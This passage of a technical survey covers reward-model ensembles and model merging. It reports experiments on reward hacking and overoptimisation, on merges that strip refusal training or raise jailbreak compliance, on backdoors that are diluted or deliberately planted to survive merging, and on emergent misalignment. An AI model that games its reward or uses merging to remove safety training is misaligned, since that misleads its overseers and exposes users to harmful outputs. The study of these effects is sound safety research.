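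Newer work on using disagreement between models to flag unreliable estimates also fits Abe and colleagues' account. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that stand in for human users. Disagreement between models separated unreliable estimates from reliable ones with a score of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.87 for differences between two estimates, but the variation in each model's own repeated answers did about as well, at 0.88. About 58 per cent of the variance in the errors was common to all the models, so disagreement can't reveal it. Subtracting one estimate from another removes the error they share, which is probably why disagreement worked better for differences.

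### Whether members differ where it matters

All of these measurements average over many inputs. For safety, rare inputs that ordinary tests leave out may matter more, and nearly identical networks can behave very differently on them.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the examples. On the usual test, their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. It ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first and so doesn't follow from it, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

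*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the failing runs as relying on something close to a count of shared words, and the better runs as using grammar. It also cites Juneja and colleagues, who found the two kinds of run in separate basins of the loss landscape.

An ensemble of such networks could still be wrong, but disagreement among its members might reveal the problem. Suppose 30 per cent of runs learn the grammatical rule, the rest learn the shortcut, and five are combined at random. The majority will use the shortcut in 84 per cent of such ensembles. In most of those cases at least one member disagrees, so an operator could catch the error by having the system abstain whenever the members differ. But in 17 per cent of all such ensembles, all five members use the shortcut, and no disagreement reveals the error.

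A builder can't reliably avoid this by picking the best runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Runs of the smaller model that scored in the top 15 per cent on one test set were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another, so nearly all of the apparent differences came from luck in the choice of test examples. Runs of the larger model did differ in underlying error, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, against 0.2 for the smaller. Ordinary test scores can therefore exaggerate the differences between runs, or conceal them, as in McCoy and colleagues' experiment.

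### Training members to disagree

Instead of hoping that random starts produce a useful dissenter, a builder can train one. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains a first network normally and then a second to minimise

error on the training data + α × agreement with the first network on unfamiliar data

The number α sets how strongly training rewards disagreement between the two networks. The unfamiliar examples don't need labels, because the method only compares the networks' answers. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors, for example, if the first network learned to seek red things, the method would push the second towards seeking doors.

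A model that disagrees with another may be the wrong one, so averaging the two isn't obviously sensible. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead learn several functions that all fit the training data but differ on the new inputs, then select one using a little extra information, such as a few correct labels. They report better results on image and text data in which the mix of cases had shifted.

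Disagreement between ensemble members can also be used solely to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) trains members to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, using an unlabelled mixture of both. It assumes that too little disagreement would miss new kinds of input, while disagreement everywhere would cause false alarms. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate collection of unfamiliar data. A recent version for satellite and aerial images, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), creates unfamiliar data by blurring each training image with probability 0.3. Several output layers on one shared network learn to label the clear images correctly and to disagree with one another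 on the blurred ones.

These methods partly meet the requirements of the consensus algorithms, which rely on members that agree on good answers and differ in their flaws. However, somebody has to supply or simulate the unfamiliar data, and an ensemble whose members have learned to disagree about blurred images may not disagree about a new kind of vehicle.

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) explains why training all the members together to make their average, which is what the operator will use, as accurate as possible generally gives worse ensembles than training them separately. Krogh and Vedelsby's formula equates the ensemble's error with the members' mean error minus their spread, so a larger spread looks like an improvement, but members can increase their spread without making their average more accurate. If the truth is 10 and two members both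 predict 11, the squared error of their average is 1. If one member's prediction then moves to 16 and the other's to 6, their spread rises from 0 to 25, but their average is still 11 and its squared error is still 1.

The paper calls this effect learner collusion, although it needs no intent, and found that it badly damaged performance on new data, probably because offsets that cancel on the training examples needn't cancel elsewhere. This kind of disagreement is also useless as a warning, because it is large whether or not the members have learned the answer. Theisen and colleagues cite a related finding by Abe and colleagues that rewarding diversity during training brought deep ensembles no significant benefit. Rewarding disagreement on familiar data, where the right answer is known, mostly pushes members away from that answer. Rewarding it on unfamiliar data avoids this problem, at least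 during training.

### Deliberately altered inputs

A person can also create an adversarial example, an image changed too slightly for anyone to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. Good performance on blurred or noisy images is weak evidence that a network will resist such attacks, because blur and noise do not target its weaknesses. Voting helps only if an alteration that fools one member leaves most of the others unaffected. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can search directly for an alteration that fools the combined system.

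*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, builds an ensemble inside one network as a defence. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the defence copies the image at several resolutions, adds random noise to each copy, and takes classifications from several depths of the network. It combines these classifications with CrossMax, an aggregation rule meant to be harder to manipulate than an average.

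This design gets its variety from resolution and depth, but the classifications still come from one network with shared layers, so there is no reason to expect their weaknesses to be independent. The added noise also makes testing harder, because the same altered image may fool the network on one attempt and fail on the next.

The measured accuracy of such a defence under attack is an upper limit on its real robustness. If a classifier keeps 60 per cent accuracy against every attack its designers tried, a better attack could lower that figure but not raise it. Operators should therefore give more weight to results from attacks tailored to the whole ensemble than to results from attacks designed for single networks.

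## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model to write answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. This also pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates, so ordinary training can exploit the reward model's errors, as an attacker would, without anyone intending it. Several groups of researchers have replaced the single reward model with an ensemble to see whether it is harder to exploit.

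### Training and using a reward model

Builders usually make a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer a person preferred. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

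Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

A reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. This is a problem for ensembles because two reward models can agree about every pair and still differ by 5 points on each answer, in which case the lower of their two scores means very little. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the scores of the two answers in each pair towards a sum of zero.

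The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The generator, meaning the model that writes the answers, produces n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The generator itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning it does, because each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

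score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability at the start)

With β = 0.01, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.023 points. With β = 0.2 it loses 0.46.

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a longer search finds more of both. Reinforcement learning also moves the generator towards answers unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model is less reliable on such answers. Beyond some point the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

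Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the real quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton instead treated the scores of a much larger "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labels the training pairs, smaller reward models are trained on those labels, and the gold model then scores the answers that the smaller ones rate highly. Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation in their experiments but did not eliminate it.

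### Three ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a number the builder chooses. The last two are conservative, because disagreement among the members lowers the combined score.

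Suppose three reward models score two answers. The table also includes a case in which all three models wrongly give answer 2 a score near 3.

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Answer 2, one model dissents | 3.0, 2.5, −1.0 | 1.50 | −1.00 | −0.08 |
| Answer 2, all three wrong | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

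When one model's score differs sharply from the others, the mean picks answer 2, while the minimum picks answer 1. The penalised mean also picks answer 1, unless λ is below about 0.16, when the penalty is too small to change the choice. But if answer 2 really is excellent and the outlying model is wrong, both conservative rules, the minimum and the penalised mean, reject the better answer.

When all three models are wrong in the same way, every rule picks answer 2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proved that a more sophisticated rule wouldn't help. If an answer's true quality is 1 and every model overrates it by 2, the scores are the same as if its quality were 3 and every model were correct, so no rule can distinguish the two cases using only the scores.

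### An experiment with a simulated human

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model method. Their generator had 1.4 billion parameters, their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model, were trained on the same 46,000 prompts, and differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues ran the experiments both with accurate labels and with 25 per cent of the labels flipped.

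Best-of-n selection used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-parameter members, all three rules raised the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were accurate and up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. Neither conservative rule showed overoptimisation, but the mean did with noisy labels.

These percentages probably overstate the gain, since the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. In direct comparisons with noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' answers higher than those of the single reward models only about 58 per cent of the time. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the figure was 72 per cent for the mean and 74 per cent for the penalised mean.

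In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small drift penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which limited how much the generator improved. Extending a run from 3,000 to 10,000 steps did not bring the problem back.

The members' disagreement suggests why the conservative rules helped. With noisy labels, training against the mean raised the variance of the members' scores about 2.5 times, so the generator moved towards answers that some members overrated and others did not. With the penalised mean, the variance rose by only about 20 per cent. Testing on held-out preferences would not have identified the vulnerable members in advance, because the reward model with the highest error did not lead to overoptimisation, while some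 with lower errors did.

One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. After training against a single reward model, the generator named the right airport and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that it was a major hub. Training against the penalised ensemble removed most of the repetition, but the answer wrongly placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

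### Why different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences for two of their three tasks, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these models. One kind combined models from different pretraining runs, and the other combined models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

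All 25 models did about equally well on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on preferences between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57 per cent of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40 per cent if they did not.

The same experiments show how far one model's errors carry over to another. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. The gain was therefore 89 per cent as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76 per cent as large when scored by models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining agree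 more because they share errors, so the additional agreement is misleading.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from features the network has already learned. Five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model learn to weight roughly the same features, so they share its blind spots. A new pretraining run starts from different random weights and uses a different sample of text, so ensemble members pretrained separately are more likely to make different errors. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had suspected that shared pretraining was the problem when their own reward model ensembles gave disappointing results.

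The table gives the share of prompts on which the answer selected by the mean score of the largest reward models beat an answer from the original generator. A bigger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences judged which answer was better.

| | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant's answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

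The T5 judge might share the ensemble members' errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data. PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models. On summaries, ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did significantly better than those whose members differed in fine-tuning, but on the assistant's answers the difference was not significant. PaLM 2 also detected more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the T5 judge did, so a judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can make the ensemble look safer than it is.

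The aggregation rule mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. With the largest members and different pretraining, the mean won on 90.0 per cent of summaries and the minimum on 88.3 per cent. The conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller members. These rules may be most useful when individual members are noisy, as they were in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where a quarter of the labels had been flipped.

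Reinforcement learning could exploit even the more diverse ensembles. When the members had 220 million parameters each and came from different pretraining runs, weakening the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score for the summaries from −0.34 to −0.82.

### Flaws that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained generators' outputs. In the preference data, about 8 per cent of the assistant's answers were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After training, the share was about 50 per cent for generators trained with three of the five individual reward models, and for those trained with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original text. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated this preference.

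The third task rewarded summaries for factual consistency with a news article. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague sentence is hard to contradict. Every ensemble member rewarded this, and varying the members' pretraining helped little.

Disagreement among ensemble members was not a useful warning of these flaws. Members tend to disagree about answers near the boundary between good and bad. But optimisation can push the generator far from that boundary, to answers unlike any in the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

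The gold-model method can miss this kind of flaw, because if the gold model also gives long answers higher scores, those answers count as good. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues found that ensembles could prevent overoptimisation while Eisenstein and colleagues found that they could not.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) merged the weights of several reward models into one model, so that only one had to be run. This can work because the models start from the same pretrained network, which keeps their weights compatible. To make the models differ, they varied the data order, the training settings and the point at which fine-tuning on preferences began.

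Averaging the weights of two reward models gave about the same accuracy on unfamiliar summaries as averaging their scores. But when 25 per cent of the training labels were flipped, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the false labels and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries than the score-averaged ensemble.

Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. In a large ensemble, averaging scores gives the feature a strength proportional to p, while averaging weights gives it a strength proportional to p². If 90 per cent of runs learn one feature and 10 per cent learn another, the ratio of their strengths is 9 to 1 with averaged scores and 81 to 1 with averaged weights. Weight averaging therefore mostly removes quirks that help a single run memorise false labels. But the same argument suggests that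 it does nothing about a flaw that every run learns, because p and p² are then both 1.

In reinforcement learning, a generator trained with the weight-averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The language model that had labelled the training preferences also judged these comparisons, so the result has the same limitation as the gold-model method. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the collapse in quality but did not prevent it or raise peak quality.

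Weight averaging also beat score averaging here, but Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two members, rather than five as in the earlier experiments, because of the computation required. Weight averaging cannot easily use members from separate pretraining runs, which were the most effective kind in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### Cheaper ensembles

Most other ways to save computation also use a single pretrained network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten scoring layers to one model with about 2 billion parameters. Each layer has only 2,048 weights, so the ten add almost nothing to the model's size. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version of dropout that gets varied scores from one model, and ensembles of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer of a shared network. *Bayesian Preference Learning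 for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports that others have used a single adapter and an estimate of the uncertainty in its weights to reduce overoptimisation in best-of-n selection.

Separate scoring layers can only reweight the same final features, while adapters can change the features themselves, so adapters should differ more from one another. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters were more effective against reward hacking, but they still inherit errors from the shared pretraining. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) used three preference data sets to test several ways of identifying which scores to trust. Deep ensembles and dropout generally did better than no uncertainty estimate, but the size of the improvement varied by data set and measure.

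### Tests on mathematical reasoning

School mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can measure overoptimisation without a gold model. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models and automated judges from three families to choose among 32 solutions from a small generator. They tested every combination of the five on 120 problems. The full ensemble selected a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of the selected solution by less than single judges did.

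None of the other aggregation rules was reliably better or worse than the plain mean. The mean picked a correct solution on 10.0 per cent of problems, and the minimum did so on 10.8 per cent. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct on about 37 per cent of problems, so the ensemble usually failed to pick a correct solution when one was available. The generator was very weak, with only 3 per cent of its solutions correct, and the test was too small to rule out modest differences between the rules.

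In a separate test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they proved that random noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error shared by all four judges.

They also derived a limit on how much the remaining error can inflate the score of the selected answer. If the error of the combined score has variance v and extreme errors are rare enough, the highest-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Reducing v by a factor of 1.5 lowers this limit by only 18 per cent. Increasing K from 32 to 181 would cancel that reduction, so an operator who adds judges but also generates more answers to choose from could easily end up no safer.

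Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to solve similar problems step by step. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

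Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from three other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. These evaluators differed more than the ensemble members in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, because they came from separate developers as well as separate pretraining runs. The aggregation rule was also fairly conservative. Averaging logarithms gives a geometric mean, so if three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the combined value is only 0.31. The generator still found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. All four evaluators were small by current standards, and more capable ones might take longer to exploit.

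Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 per cent of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. Accuracy then declined only slightly, and with 10 per cent it stayed stable. By Afrin and Shihab's proof, no combination of scores can replace the outside information that these answers supply. Correct answers are easy to provide for arithmetic, but summaries and open-ended advice have no answer key, so a developer would have to keep collecting human judgements of the generator's latest outputs. Those judgements may share some of the reward models' flaws, such as a preference for longer answers.

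## Experiments with models merged by averaging their weights

Ramé and colleagues merged reward models to save computation, and developers now merge language models for the same reason. Someone who wants a chatbot that is also good at mathematics can average a chat model's weights with a mathematics model's in minutes, without any training data. Public collections hold tens of thousands of merged models. A merged model isn't equivalent to an ensemble of the original models, and its faults can be quite different from theirs.

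### Averaging weights is not averaging outputs

If a network with two weights, a and b, outputs a·b·x, then the settings (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both give 2x. Averaging the outputs of these two models gives 2x, but averaging their weights gives (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

For this network the gap has an exact formula. If the members' weights are (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), then

average of the outputs − output of the average = (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)x / 4

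With (2, 1) and (2.1, 1.1), the gap is only 0.0025x, so merging similar members is almost the same as averaging their outputs. When the members' weights are far apart, the merged model can produce an output that neither member produces. The settings (2, 0) and (0, 1) both output zero, but their average, (1, 0.5), outputs 0.5x.

The guarantee for averaged outputs under a convex loss doesn't apply to averaged weights. If the correct answer is 2x, both members of the first pair are always correct, but their merged model is wrong on every input except zero.

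Many different settings of a large network's weights compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output. Two networks may therefore have learned the same features in different positions, in which case averaging their weights blends unrelated features. *Model Merging* (2026) describes methods that first reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, after which averaging often gives a network about as good as the originals. Most people who merge language models avoid the problem by merging models that were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

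### Why a shared starting point helps

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the error stays low everywhere on the straight line between their weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested 30 evenly spaced points on this line. They subtracted the average error of the two networks from the highest error on the line, and counted the networks as connected if the difference was less than 2 percentage points.

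In the first experiment, the two networks in each pair started from identical random weights and differed only in the order of the training images and the random alterations made to them. Except in a small network for handwritten digits, error rose to the level of random guessing when the weights were set between those of the two trained networks. Identical starting weights therefore did not ensure that two networks could be averaged successfully.

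Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while, copied it, and trained the two copies separately. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 network needed only 2,000 shared steps out of 63,000 for the barrier to disappear. A larger network on ImageNet needed to share about 20 per cent of its training. To check that this wasn't just because the copies had less time to drift apart, they gave the copies of two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split. The results were the same.

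In Fort and colleagues' account, early training determines which valley of the loss landscape a model ends up in. The members of a deep ensemble usually end up in different valleys, so a plain average of their weights is useless. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model usually stay in the same valley. Merging therefore works best on members with a shared history, but these are also the most likely to share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models.

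### Model soups and task arithmetic

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP, an image model, on ImageNet with different training settings. They then averaged the copies' weights, instead of keeping only the best copy as is usual, and called the result a soup. A "uniform" soup includes every copy. To make a "greedy" soup, they went through the copies from best to worst and kept each one only if adding it to the average didn't lower accuracy on held-out images.

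| | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble averaging outputs | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The greedy soup nearly matched the ensemble while needing only as much computation to run as one model. The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single model on familiar images but 3.6 points better on shifted ones. This may be because fine-tuning can damage performance on shifted data, and averaging many fine-tuned models produces weights closer to the pretrained model than those of the individual models. With a much larger model the gains were small, from 90.78 to 90.94 per cent on ImageNet and from 84.7 to 85.0 per cent on shifted images.

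Soups combine models trained for the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, extended the idea to different tasks. They defined a task vector τ as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. A merge of two models is then

pretrained weights + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)

where the builder chooses λ. Setting λ to ½ gives the plain average.

Averaging the weights of two models halves any change that only one model's fine-tuning made, but preserves any change that both made equally. If one model's fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.4 and the other's left it alone, the average raises it by 0.2. If both raised it by 0.4, the average does too. The merged model's behaviour need not change in proportion to its weights.

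Ilharco and colleagues tested merging on eight image tasks. Adding the task vectors of two models gave a single model with, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. Adding all eight gave 91.2 per cent. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the task vector from the original model, which reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent with little loss of fluency. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same subtraction can remove safety training.

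### What merging does to safety training

In 2024, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues reported that merging specialist models into a safety-trained one makes it less safe, and that a single unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. They measured safety with an automated classifier that judged answers to a fixed list of prompts. As a remedy, they generated synthetic safety data and used it to optimise each merge.

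In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied what they merged more systematically, creating 120 merged models. They merged each of three safety-trained models with either a harmless mathematics skill or an "uncensored" variant that no longer refused harmful requests, using four merging methods and five values of λ from 0.2 to 1. The table shows how often the models complied with 400 harmful requests. A response counted as compliance only if two automated judges both classified it as harmful.

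| | Before merging | With the mathematics skill | With the uncensored variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

On Qwen and Llama, a larger share of the uncensored variant made the merged model steadily more compliant and therefore less safe. Adding the mathematics skill did not make these models less safe, and the apparent improvement came largely from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. On Mistral, which had weak safety training, even the mathematics skill raised compliance. The four merging methods gave nearly identical results.

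A fixed list of prompts can also make a merge look safer than it is. The Qwen and Llama mathematics merges had both looked safe when tested this way, but when Ma and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the model, the Qwen merges complied with 28 to 38 per cent of a sample of harmful requests and the Llama merges with at most 12 per cent. The unmerged Qwen models also complied more often than the unmerged Llama models, so the merges had probably inherited the weakness.

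*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examined merges between an instruction-tuned model and the pretrained model it came from. As the share of pretrained weights grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell towards those of the pretrained model. Scores on a standard test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 per cent for Qwen. The paper argues that such a merge must be at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. The measurements are consistent with this, but averaging the weights doesn't guarantee it, because a merged model can do things that neither original model does. It may also follow instructions better than the pretrained model, which would make it more useful to someone with bad intentions.

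Merging can damage safety even when both members were trained for it. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a billion-parameter model, one to rate how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They merged the two with equal weight. Besides plain averaging, they tried TIES, which drops small changes and keeps the direction with the larger total where the members' changes point in opposite directions.

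| | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The merges kept most of the refusals but almost none of the ability to tell degrees of harm apart, a task on which random ratings would be right 25 per cent of the time. The members' task vectors (the changes training made to their weights) were nearly at right angles, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusing model had trained on far more examples, and its changes were four to five times larger in every layer, so it had more influence on the merge even when the models were averaged equally.

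The refusing model's larger training set doesn't fully explain why the merged model rated requests poorly. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on as few examples as the rating model had, the plain average of the two models' weights still rated only 10.5 per cent of requests correctly. An operator could have preserved both skills by keeping the models separate and using one to rate requests and the other to refuse them.

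Newer methods try to restore safety during the merge. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, found that mixing a specialist model's task vector with one from safety training made the specialist safer and kept it useful. *SafeMERGE* merges only the layers where the fine-tuned model has moved away from safe behaviour. Ma and colleagues outline a method that measures how much a task vector overlaps with the directions that control refusal, then removes the overlap. They concede that this can't repair a model that was fragile before the merge.

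### How planted behaviours fade

Merging can weaken a member's bad properties for the same reason that it weakens the good ones. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether merging removes backdoors. They merged copies of BERT fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Five of the copies each had a different backdoor that produced a chosen wrong answer. The table averages the results over the five backdoors.

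| | Backdoor gives the chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Compromised model alone | 95.0% |
| Compromised model averaged with one clean model | 51.3% |
| All five compromised models averaged together | 25.5% |
| All five averaged with one clean model | 23.1% |
| Clean model alone | 18.4% |

The clean model also gives some of these answers because it makes ordinary mistakes, so 18.4 per cent is roughly the lowest rate we could expect. Merging the five compromised models produced one that was nearly clean, without reducing accuracy on normal reviews. Averaging cut each backdoor's weight changes to a fifth because only one model had them, but it preserved the changes needed to judge reviews, which all five shared.

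Dilution worked better on some tasks than on others. On news articles, merging all six models cut the rate from 91.0 to 2.8 per cent, close to the clean model's 2.1. On a task that tests whether a sentence answers a question, the rate fell only to 26.5 per cent, compared with 15.4 for the clean model. Merging only two models also produces much less dilution. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) merged a clean model with a compromised one and found that the merged model inherited the backdoor much as it would an ordinary skill.

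These backdoors weren't designed for merging. *BadMerging* (2024) showed that a single compromised member can corrupt the whole merged model if the attacker prepares for merging. Averaging is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidents and careless attackers, but it offers little protection against an attacker who expects it. Consensus sampling handles a corrupted member by keeping the models separate.

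### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It matters for merging because both the person who fine-tuned the model and the person who downloads it to merge may be unaware of it.

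Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured what happens when such a model is merged with a well-behaved one. They used versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B that others had fine-tuned on bad medical or risky financial advice. Each version's fine-tuning was contained in an adapter, so they merged the adapters and left the rest of the model alone:

merged adapter = (1 − λ) × misaligned adapter + λ × partner adapter

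They rescaled the partner to match the size of the misaligned adapter, so that λ means the same thing for every pair. A language model judged the answers. The table shows how much of the broad misbehaviour remained, first with a harmless partner and then with one that had learned the other kind of bad advice.

| Partner's share, λ | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, harmless partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
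|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |

When the misaligned adapter was averaged with a harmless partner, the misbehaviour fell much faster than the adapter's share of the mix. An equal mix halved the adapter's changes but removed about 99 per cent of the broad misbehaviour, though diluting the adapter by only a tenth left more than three-quarters of it. The financial versions needed more dilution than the medical ones, so a mixing weight that removes the misbehaviour from one model may not remove it from another.

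Misalignment barely faded when both merged models were misaligned, even though one had learned bad medical advice and the other bad financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests why: four unrelated kinds of bad advice all draw on the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity, and those directions exist before fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. If both adapters push the model along these shared directions, averaging them would barely weaken that push. This is an inference, since the experiment dealt with activations and merging acts on weights. The paper also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made broad misalignment worse, which fits this explanation.

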